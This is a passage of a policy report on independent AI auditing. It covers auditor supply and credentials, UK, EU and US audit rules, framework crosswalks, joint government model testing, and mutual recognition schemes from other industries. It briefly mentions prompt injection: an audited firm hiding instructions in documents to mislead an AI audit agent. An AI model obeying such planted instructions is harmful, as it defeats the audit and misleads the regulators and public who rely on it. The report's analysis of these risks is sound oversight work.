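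DSIT also projected that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would mean growth of about 30% a year. At current output per worker, the sector would then need more than 230,000 people, so growth on that scale would require either rapid hiring or a great deal of automation.

### What personal credentials show

Most credentials for AI auditors cover only part of the job. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) to people who already hold an audit qualification, so it suits experienced auditors who need to learn about AI. The AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) from the IAPP, a privacy association, focuses on law and governance and doesn't require holders to know how to conduct an audit.

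Other certificates are specific to ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) announced that its lead auditor certificate had gained UKAS accreditation on 18 August 2026, and the US body ANAB has accredited TRECCERT's. Both training companies advertise themselves as the first in the world, but each means the first with its own accreditor. Accreditation is evidence that the exam is fair and impartial, but not direct evidence that someone who passed can find a fault in a model.

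The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses, according to Brown, whose firm sells its own auditor certificate. Unlike an exam, a code could give a professional body grounds to expel an auditor who hides a conflict of interest. But an expelled auditor could keep working wherever the law doesn't require membership.

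Buyers have reason to be wary of quick routes into the profession. The *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a brochure from the training company GSDC, describes each step towards becoming an auditor as achievable "in weeks, not years". A newcomer could pass the course in that time but would still need years more experience to meet the requirement in ISO/IEC 42006.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

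The UK roadmap of September 2025 was meant to address these problems together. *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, a law firm's summary by Bourne and Leader, lists the four obstacles the roadmap named. It was unclear which standards assurance firms should meet, and firms struggled to find people with the right mix of skills. Companies were reluctant to share information with assessors, sometimes because they didn't know what an assessor needed. There were also few places for joint research on new methods.

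The government considered three ways to raise quality, which the accountants' body ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) compares.

| Model | What it would certify or accredit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual auditors | AI changes quickly, and a regulated professional body may be premature |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Cost and delay could exclude small firms |
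| Accreditation | The whole firm | Too few technical standards exist |

The government chose to start with individuals rather than firms. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It also planned guidelines on sharing information and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. According to the roadmap, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the market was too "nascent" for general requirements that firms could be certified against.

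Certifying individual auditors first makes sense for ethics and audit method, which are fairly settled. It is harder to write an exam on how many red-team attempts are enough, because experts still disagree. Accreditation of firms went ahead quickly where a standard already existed. BSI had UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by late November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), though CEPA dates it to January 2026.

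It is unclear whether the roadmap has survived the change of government. The new government doesn't appear to have said whether it will keep the policy. The official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, though that doesn't mean it has been withdrawn. Some work had begun by May 2026, when Brown wrote that the UK was funding pilots. Publication of the code of ethics and skills framework would be a better sign that the roadmap is continuing. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, expected both in the consortium's first year.

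### How many auditors would be needed?

A rough calculation helps show where the shortage of auditors is. Suppose 10,000 ordinary high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, needed an outside audit every year. This assumption deliberately goes beyond current law, since the EU lets most developers of such systems assess themselves.

*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the certifier Sensiba to the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006, gives 8.5 auditor days for a company that builds its own AI systems and has 26 to 45 people working on AI. Adding 11.5 days to test the system itself brings the total to 20.

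If eight frontier developers were each audited by a team of ten people working for 100 days, at $1,000 per person per day, each audit would cost $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated the same amount as the minimum for moderate assurance.

| | Ordinary systems | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits a year | 10,000 | 8 |
| Auditor days per audit | 20 | 1,000 |
| Audit days one person can work in a year | 150 | 150 |
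| Full-time auditors needed | About 1,330 | About 53 |

If there were twice as many ordinary systems and each took twice as long to audit, the world would need about 5,300 auditors. That is still fewer than half the number of people who work in AI assurance in the UK, although many of them couldn't do the job today.

Timing could make the shortage worse. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an online guide, warns that demand for notified bodies will bunch around a single date. If developers left all 10,000 audits to the last six months before a deadline, they would need about 2,670 auditors, many of whom would have little to do afterwards.

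### Is the shortage really one of people?

For ordinary systems, the lack of agreed criteria seems to be the bigger problem. The 20-day estimate assumes that the auditor knows at the start what counts as a pass, but Brown reports that auditors mostly have to write their own criteria. If that added ten days to each audit, the work would take 2,000 auditors instead of 1,330. Agreeing on criteria would then do as much to meet demand as training 670 more auditors.

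In April 2026, Virginia ordered a study of whether independent verification of AI is feasible and whether measurable indicators of risk are available. The EU hasn't settled what its assessors must know. A list of planned guidance on IPEX, an exchange for EU parliamentary documents, includes guidelines on the competences of AI Act assessment bodies.

There is also a shortage of skills. EU lawmakers limited outside assessment in the AI Act's early years, citing certifiers' current experience in product safety and the different risks of AI, according to *Recital 125*, DATUREX's reproduction of the Act's text. More training would help, but it would be wasted on firms that can't get a designation.

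Audits of frontier developers face a shortage of both people and access. If six organisations each had ten suitable people, those 60 people could just about do eight audits. But the evaluators' open letter on embedded assessors calls for several organisations at each company, and three full teams per developer would take 160 people. Conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, especially if they excluded anyone who had recently worked for a competitor.

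Hiring more auditors won't help if a developer refuses them access or spends months negotiating over what they may see. For ordinary companies, ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to tell the client that the audit can't go ahead if the client withholds confidential information needed for an adequate audit. A frontier developer has less to lose from this where the rules allow it to proceed without an outside evaluator, as the EU's Code of Practice does when the developer looks for a qualified one and can't find one.

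### Training, pay, pooling and AI-assisted auditing

Training new auditors takes years. Someone who starts a first IT job in 2027 can't meet ISO/IEC 42006's experience rule before 2031. Retraining experienced IT auditors and data-protection officers is quicker, because some of them mainly lack a year of work with AI. Quick courses could certify people before they are competent, but a practical exam with planted faults for candidates to find would guard against this.

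Registers, such as the one California plans, help buyers find auditors and help regulators exclude dishonest ones. They don't create new auditors, and buyers may treat a listing as proof of skill.

Higher pay would probably do more for frontier audits. If a specialist earns $150,000 at an audit organisation and could earn $500,000 at a developer, closing that gap for all 53 auditors would cost about $18.6 million a year, or $2.3 million for each of the eight developers. That is less than 0.5% of revenue even for a company that only just meets Illinois's $500 million threshold. However, higher salaries would make auditors more dependent on a developer that paid them directly, so the money should come from a shared fund. Better pay could also draw people away from regulators, which are short of staff too.

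Sharing rare specialists across audits makes better use of their time. If each frontier audit needed 15 days from an expert in biological weapons, one person could cover all eight developers in 120 days. But that person would see every company's secrets, and one blind spot could affect all eight audits. Having two or three experts take turns would reduce the risk from blind spots at a modest cost.

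AI could save far more time, and assessors have begun to use it. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a November 2026 panel in Barcelona on how notified bodies, medical-device makers and others use AI. An AI agent can read thousands of documents, compare a policy with the records, or run a red-team test overnight. If AI cut an ordinary audit from twenty days to ten, the number of auditors needed would fall from 1,330 to about 670.

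The audited company could try to deceive the agent, for example by hiding instructions in the documents it hands over. A firm that used Claude to audit Anthropic could also compromise its independence by relying on its client's product. The agent can also miss important things, as it did in Anthropic's sabotage test until a human read its transcripts.

Shared tools would also make different auditors' mistakes more alike. If two firms each miss 10% of serious faults and their methods fail independently, both will miss only 1%, but that share could rise to 10% if they rely on the same AI tool. Auditors can reduce that risk by using models from several developers, none of them the client, and by reading a random sample of the records that the AI judged harmless. If the reading took two days, an ordinary audit would take 12 days instead of 20, and 10,000 such audits would need about 800 auditors.

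## How have governments tried to align their audit criteria?

Governments have mapped their AI frameworks against one another's, asked developers the same questions, run joint tests, adopted common standards and copied each other's laws. Copying laws has produced the closest alignment. The laws regulating frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, although only Illinois requires an audit. Across national borders, governments now share some vocabulary and test methods but hardly any thresholds for passing. A bill in Congress would replace the three states' main rules with a national set, but it was still in committee in early September 2026.

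*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study by Howell and Ifayemi for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warns governments against settling for the weakest criteria they can all accept. It distinguishes two measures of how well policies fit together: how easily a company can comply with several of them at once, and whether auditors and the public can hold companies to good practice across borders. Two countries that both dropped their bias tests would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

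### How a crosswalk is made

In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a crosswalk, or table of matching requirements, between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. Other crosswalks link each of these to ISO/IEC 42001.

To make a crosswalk between two frameworks, drafters split both documents into single requirements, because a clause that contains three duties may match three different places in the other document. For each requirement, they look for text in the other framework that serves the same purpose. Some requirements have one counterpart, some have several and some have none. The drafters should also record how close each match is, because otherwise a slight overlap can look like a full match. NIST's guidance on mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents distinguishes cases where two requirements are equal, one contains the other, they only overlap,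 or they are unrelated.

Readers also can't safely chain crosswalks. Suppose framework A requires a company to test its system and record the results, B requires it to record and publish them, and C requires it to publish them and train its staff. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C share no requirements.

A crosswalk saves an auditor time by showing where to find evidence the company has already prepared. The maker of the hiring tool could write one risk assessment and file it under three headings, instead of writing three separate assessments. The auditor would still have to read the original requirements before deciding whether the assessment meets them.

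### Risk assessment before release

The hiring tool's maker tests an update and finds that it rejects qualified applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones. The company records this, decides that the tool's speed outweighs the higher rejection rate, and releases the update. The rules in this table require different things, even though a crosswalk could put them all in one row under "risk assessment".

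| Rules | What they ask for | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | A decision on whether development or release should go ahead | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes | The company |
| AI Verify | Documents showing that the company followed the process | The company |
| EU AI Act | Tests before sale, and a remaining risk that is acceptable | The company first, but authorities can overrule it |

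The company could satisfy the first three rows with good paperwork if it had followed its own criteria. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, an authority could decide that the remaining risk to older applicants was unacceptable, however well the company had documented it. The timing of assessments also differs. ISO/IEC 42001 ties them to a schedule and to significant changes, so a company that classed the update as minor might not do a new one.

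Rules for frontier developers use "risk" and "release" in still other senses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and use the results to decide whether to deploy a model. Like the Illinois law, the draft covers only catastrophic risk, so bias against older applicants wouldn't count. Giving the model to an outside tester wouldn't count as deployment, but a developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. By contrast, a rule that applies only before sale could leave an internal model unexamined for months.

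A table that matched only headings would not show these differences. A more useful crosswalk would add columns for whose risk is considered, what event triggers the duty, who sets the limit and what happens if the result is bad.

### The G7 reporting framework

The G7 countries have a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, called the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. They gave developers one set of questions to answer, rather than mapping existing frameworks themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was still working out how to monitor the code when Howell and Ifayemi wrote in 2024. It launched a reporting framework in February 2025, and about 20 organisations published answers in the first round that April.

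The questions cover seven areas, including how a developer identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-made content. The developer answers them once, and regulators and customers in different countries can read the same answers. Because the headings are fixed, an omission is easier to notice than in a company's own safety report.

The framework isn't an audit, though, because developers describe their own practices, the OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and nobody judges whether the practices are adequate. Two developers could both report using outside red teams when one had done far more testing than the other. Howell and Ifayemi urged the G7 to add detail on thresholds, relevant risks, and the form and content of the documents developers should produce. Without that detail, readers can't use the published answers to compare how well companies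 performed.

An auditor could still use the answers as a list of public claims to check. If a developer reported that it tests every model before release to see whether it gives help with biological weapons, the auditor could ask for dated records of the last three tests. The auditor could then report on a claim that readers in several countries had already seen.

### What governments learned from testing together

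Government AI institutes have also tried to run the same tests and get comparable results. They work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group once known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their first exercise in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

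Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025, with participants including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. They tested two open-weight models on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI judges didn't always agree with human reviewers.

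Some of the differences came from the testing itself. The network concluded that testers needed translations that fit the local culture, instructions for AI judges that they had tried out on difficult cases, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers. Suppose a request for help with tax fraud is translated into another language, but the tax it describes doesn't exist in the second country. The model may misinterpret the request and give a useless reply. One reviewer would mark the reply as safe, and another as unsafe because the model tried to help.

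The small number of prompts per language also limits what the exercise can show. If the testers spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each language had about 120 for each type of harm. A model might give 12 unsafe replies in one language and 18 in another, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the model were equally safe in both.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. Participants took tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with the test methods rather than ranking the models. This was sensible because agent tests have many settings that testers can easily leave out of a report, such as how many attempts the agent gets at each task.

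Joint exercises therefore help governments build shared evidence more than shared criteria. Two governments can use them to learn why their figures differ, and the network's guidance on automated evaluations gives later testers a common method. But the institutes didn't agree on a limit for unsafe replies in Telugu.

### Europe adopted some international standards and wrote others

Two countries can also align their criteria by using the same standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, can adopt an international standard without changing its text. Their members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

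Governments have tried to align their audit criteria by adopting shared international standards for AI. These include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, ISO/IEC 23053, which describes how machine-learning systems are built, ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on risk management, and now ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. An auditor in Madrid and one in Singapore can therefore use the same vocabulary and look for the same management processes. However, the EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of an AI system, which prevails in Europe.

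The European bodies wrote their own standards where the AI Act required something the international standards didn't provide. Besides EN 18286, they have been drafting standards on risk management, data quality, bias and cybersecurity. For risk management, adopting the international standard, ISO/IEC 23894, wasn't enough because it uses ISO's definition of risk, which differs from the AI Act's. It also consists of recommendations, so an auditor couldn't use it to establish that a company had met a legal duty.

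Writing separate standards has drawbacks. White reports that some EU organisations say they can't comply with the Act properly without the standards they were promised. A developer that sells in both Europe and Asia may also need two risk assessments for the same product. But if Europe had adopted the international text, a company could have been presumed compliant without showing that it had protected the people the law is meant to protect.

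### Three US states share a template

US states have aligned their rules by copying legislation. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, New York then rewrote its own to match, and Illinois followed in 2026. According to US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical. The core duties also match, including publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

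OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Matching state laws can create a national standard when Congress hasn't passed one. This works because a frontier developer normally releases the same model nationwide, so it has little reason to write a separate safety framework for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise describes the three laws as a national standard in practice.

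The copies differ in more than the Illinois audit requirement. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it in Illinois, but within 15 days under California's law. Illinois also requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to update those employees monthly, while New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

Each state's attorney general also enforces its law separately, so the three could interpret the same sentence differently, for example when deciding whether a developer's misleading safety claim was "reasonable". An auditor has good reason to reuse the same checklist when the wording is identical, but California doesn't have to accept a conclusion reached in Illinois.

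### Congress's plan for licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes its audit rules as a large expansion of the idea in the Illinois bill, which had just passed the state legislature. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's verifiers are also called IVOs, but the federal draft would make using one compulsory.

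The verifier would report every six months on whether the developer had followed the law and its own safety framework. It would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, which auditors in Illinois don't have to do. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government.

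Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the draft doesn't explain how to compare the two. Two verifiers could sincerely disagree about the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If one puts it at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100, the first expects an average of one death a year and the second expects 100. They would then have to weigh those deaths against benefits such as faster drug research, which are at least as hard to estimate.

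The draft handles some of this uncertainty through licensing. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the director would approve them or refuse a licence. The director would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The nonprofit Fathom praises the later version of the plan for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. That flexibility would suit a fast-changing technology, but it would also let a developer look for the most lenient licensed verifier. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so their main concern would be losing their licence.

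The June draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override the three frontier laws. It is less clear which parts of them it would override, because the draft would still allow state rules on what happens when a model is deployed or afterwards. It might override a duty to assess a model during development but leave in place a duty to publish a report at release. The audit rules would also expire after three years. If verifiers began work at the one-year deadline, they would have time for about four rounds of audits.

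Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, while a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the House draft bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the same framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two tiers of audit. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and only "very large" ones would need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

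| | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| How often | Yearly | Every six months | Yearly |
| Are the safeguards adequate? | Not part of the audit | Licensed verifier decides | Licensed verifier decides for those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending |
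| Who sees the report | Public, with redactions | Federal director, and state attorneys general who ask | Public, with redactions (compliance audit) |

All three texts use the term "large frontier developer", but the FRONTIER Act applies it to a different set of companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development in the past three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The reverse would be true for a developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over the same periods.

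The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The first of those two companies would therefore lose its Illinois audit and get no federal audit in its place. But the bill would be stricter than Illinois law for the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

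The bill isn't close to becoming law. As of early September, the House had referred it to two committees and taken no further action, according to LegiScan's legislation-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Do California's auditor laws add to fragmentation?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up the state's system of designated and registered auditors. It argued that the bills would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, supported both bills and also called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

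People outside the industry share this concern. White quotes Sara Rendtorff-Smith, head of the OECD's AI division, as warning that fragmentation raises compliance costs and makes it harder to sell AI across borders. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case for a single federal standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform rules with "a fifty-state patchwork".

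SB 813 instructs the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which is the best answer to the alliance. If the state follows this instruction closely, a firm that already audits under an international standard should have little to change.

The complaint is stronger against AB 1405, because its registration rule applies even to a firm that is already accredited in Britain or has done the developer's Illinois audit. Registration should be cheap, since it mostly involves disclosing information. Following a second set of independence rules could cost more, because a firm might have to replace staff who were acceptable under the first.

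Waiting for international standards would also have a drawback, because nobody can say when the international red-teaming specification or the missing European standards will be ready. But California's criteria for IVOs aren't due until January 2028, so the state could still adopt whatever international standards exist by then and write its own rules only for the gaps.

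## How do other industries get audits accepted abroad?

In other industries, buyers and regulators accept foreign audits because they have agreed on who checks the auditors. Under the broadest arrangement, the bodies that accredit certifiers and laboratories of every kind examine one another. Governments have made narrower arrangements for IT security products, medical devices and a few other goods. All of these arrangements let somebody refuse a foreign certificate or limit what it can be used for. The broadest one already covers ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but audits of frontier developers would meet few of the conditions these arrangements depend on.

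| Arrangement | Who checks the auditor | What others accept | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide accreditation | Accreditation bodies, which examine one another | Certificates and test results from accredited bodies | Any buyer or regulator, unless a law says otherwise |
| Common Criteria (IT security) | Government certification schemes, which also assess one another | Certificates up to a fixed depth of evaluation | Governments, for deeper evaluations and for products that protect classified information |
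| Medical Device Single Audit Program | The participating regulators | One audit report on the manufacturer's processes | Each regulator, which can still inspect the manufacturer itself |
| EU-US agreement of 1998 | The government of the exporting side | Test reports and certificates in listed sectors | Either side, by challenging a particular body |

### Accreditation bodies examine one another

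Suppose a certifier in Singapore gives the hiring tool's maker an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an employer in Canada has never heard of the certifier. The employer can look up which accreditation body approved the certifier, but may know nothing about that body either. The worldwide arrangement gives the employer a reason to trust that body, because accreditation bodies in other countries have examined it.

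Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran this system, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies. A single organisation, Global ACI, replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Existing recognition continues without a break. In its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), Global ACI expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to remain in use until at least January 2029.

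Six regional bodies organise most of the examinations. Under the procedure published by APAC (2026), the regional body for Asia and the Pacific, for example, a new applicant must have operated for at least three years and have accredited at least two certifiers or laboratories in each field it wants to cover. A team from other accreditation bodies reads its documents, interviews its staff and watches its assessors examine a certifier. A separate panel reviews the team's report, and a council of members decides whether to admit the applicant. The members examine it again at least every four years. They can suspend it, normally for up to six months, or expel it.

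Peers might go easy on each other, since today's examiner may be examined next year. To limit this, APAC normally bars the same person from leading two successive evaluations of one body, and discourages two bodies from leading each other's evaluations within a short time. Employers donate their evaluators' time, so the body being evaluated pays only expenses. Evaluators from other regions also examine the regional bodies, under rules from IAF/ILAC (2025). The system therefore relies on peers checking each other, with no higher authority above them.

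Members of an accreditation arrangement agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. In its rules for the former laboratory arrangement, ILAC (2022) described the goal as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". It also stated that the arrangement had no binding effect in domestic or international law, so a regulator that had not signed it could ignore it.

Many governments and customers still want accreditation from a particular national body. The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy* requires assessment bodies that work for the UK market to be accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, unless a mutual recognition agreement applies. BSI advertises its British, Dutch and American accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 as an achievement. This is partly marketing, but holding all three would have little value if every customer accepted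 any one of them.

The EU treats foreign accreditation differently depending on whether the law requires the assessment. The European Commission's handbook on product rules, the *Blue Guide* (2022), explains that when an assessment is voluntary, customers may rely on certificates issued under foreign accreditation. When it is compulsory, national authorities may refuse such certificates if the foreign accreditation body doesn't meet EU rules, even if it belongs to the worldwide arrangement. Those rules require each country to have a single public accreditation body, which must not seek profit or compete for clients. Within the EU, authorities must accept certificates backed by another member state's accreditation body if that body has passed peer evaluation.

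A legislature can make the arrangement binding in its own country by writing it into law. Global ACI offers a model clause that requires certificates to come from bodies that one of its signatories has accredited for the relevant standard and scope. A country with no AI certifiers of its own could adopt that clause and immediately have eligible foreign ones.

APAC (2026) already lists AI management systems among the fields its arrangement covers, under the general heading of management-system certification. A member already recognised under a heading can add a new field within it by declaring that it has met the requirements. Its peers then examine the new work fully at its next scheduled evaluation. If that rule applies to AI, up to four years could pass before anyone from outside an accreditation body watches it assess an AI certifier. APAC had 222 evaluators and technical experts in September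 2025, some of them still provisional, for fields ranging from food safety to blood tests.

### Common Criteria limits how deep a recognised evaluation can go

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer hires a laboratory to test a particular version of its product against written security requirements. A certification scheme checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which the other governments in the standard's recognition arrangement agree to recognise.

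Some Common Criteria members issue certificates and others only accept them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025. The Cypriot government can rely on foreign evaluations without building its own certification scheme. A similar arrangement for AI audits would suit countries with no AI auditors.

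Evaluations have seven levels of depth, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL 2, the evaluator tests the product and studies its design documents, and at EAL 4 also examines source code. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, governments have to recognise certificates only up to EAL 2, or up to EAL 4 if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile". A product evaluated at EAL 5 without such a profile counts abroad as only EAL 2.

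The cap was higher under the original arrangement of 2000, which recognised evaluations up to EAL 4 without a shared profile. Its replacement took effect in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German security agency BSI. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so two laboratories are more likely to disagree, which is probably part of the reason for the lower limit.

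A collaborative profile reduces this problem by fixing the requirements and the tests for one type of product. An international group of experts writes and updates it. In late 2025, for example, the group for disk-encryption products was taking public comments on changes to individual tests. Governments will therefore trust a foreign laboratory to do a deeper evaluation if they have already agreed on what that evaluation should involve.

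They are also cautious about private certifiers. Private firms can issue certificates under EUCC, the EU's own certification scheme based on Common Criteria. But according to FMV, the agency responsible for Sweden's scheme, the wider arrangement will recognise such a certificate only if a government participant also licenses the firms that do the evaluation and certification, and then oversees each certificate individually.

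### One medical-device audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a manufacturer have one audit of its quality management system instead of several. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use the resulting report, according to training material from the FDA, the US regulator.

A medical-device manufacturer hires an auditing organisation authorised by the participating countries' regulators. The auditors check the company against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical-device quality systems, and against the requirements of each participating country where it sells. They might check once how the company investigates complaints, then check separately that it reports injuries to each regulator by that regulator's deadline. If one eight-day audit replaces five national inspections of four days each, the company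 hosts auditors for 12 fewer days.

The regulators have agreed on a common audit but use the results differently. Canada requires MDSAP certification for all but the lowest-risk devices. Brazil uses the reports to issue its own manufacturing certificates for higher-risk devices, which spares manufacturers a years-long inspection backlog, according to the online guide MedDeviceGuide. The FDA accepts the reports only in place of routine inspections. *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* notes that Japan may waive its on-site audit and that the EU is only an observer.

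This flexibility probably made the programme easier to join, since each regulator shares the evidence but still makes its own decisions, including whether to allow the device on the market. Canada's decision to make the audit compulsory also helped, because a manufacturer that needs it for Canada has good reason to use it in the other four countries too. Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026), consultants who follow the programme, report that 7,357 facilities took part in June 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier, although only Canada required it.

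### The EU-US agreement worked in some sectors

The EU and the United States made a more ambitious agreement in 1998. Each side keeps its own product rules but lets approved bodies on the other side assess products against them. An American laboratory can test a radio against European rules, and European authorities must accept the result. This saves the manufacturer from shipping the radio abroad for testing, though the laboratory has to learn the foreign rules.

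The US government and the EU each choose which of their own bodies may do this work. The European Commission notes that authorities must accept certificates from these bodies whether or not the other side used accreditation to select them. The Trade Compliance Center's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* therefore makes recognition conditional, in its preamble, on confidence in the other side's "continued reliability". Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows for agreements of this kind.

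The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States has annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, drug manufacturing and medical devices. The annexes for telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and boats came into use, but those for electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned. The drug manufacturing annex went unused until the two sides rewrote it in 2017. The FDA then assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately and had recognised all of them by July 2019.

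The regulators' attitudes seem to explain much of the difference. The US telecommunications regulator was already handing certification to private bodies, and a faulty radio is more likely to cause interference than an injury. The US workplace-safety agency wanted to do its own approval of the laboratories that test electrical equipment, which removed most of the benefit of the agreement. More than 20 years later, *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, from the trade think tank ECIPE, was still proposing a new annex for electrical equipment and machinery.

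TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of European and American consumer organisations, argued that these agreements should not cover sensitive areas of health, safety and the environment. That rule would exclude most AI audits worth having. The later success with drug factories suggests that it is too strict, since the FDA accepted foreign inspections in a dangerous industry after examining the inspectors, although this took about two decades.

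### The PIP breast implants

Recognition also spreads an auditor's mistakes. In the EU, a medical device that has passed its assessment carries the CE mark, and every member state must presume it complies with the law. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland certified them, but PIP was filling implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel.

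The fraud came to light after an inspection of PIP's premises in March 2010, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. By then, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, FDAnews reports. The other EU countries had not needed to examine the implants because one notified body had already examined them.

TÜV Rheinland argued that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). That was roughly what the law required. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

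PIP's business records would have shown that it was using unapproved gel. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the approved gel PIP bought and the implants it made. For example, if each implant needed 300 grams of gel and PIP had bought three tonnes, it could have filled 10,000 implants, so sales of 50,000 would have proved that it was using something else. AVERI proposes a similar check for AI companies, which would compare a company's computing power with its declared training runs. An auditor who only asks whether a company follows its procedures would not make either comparison.

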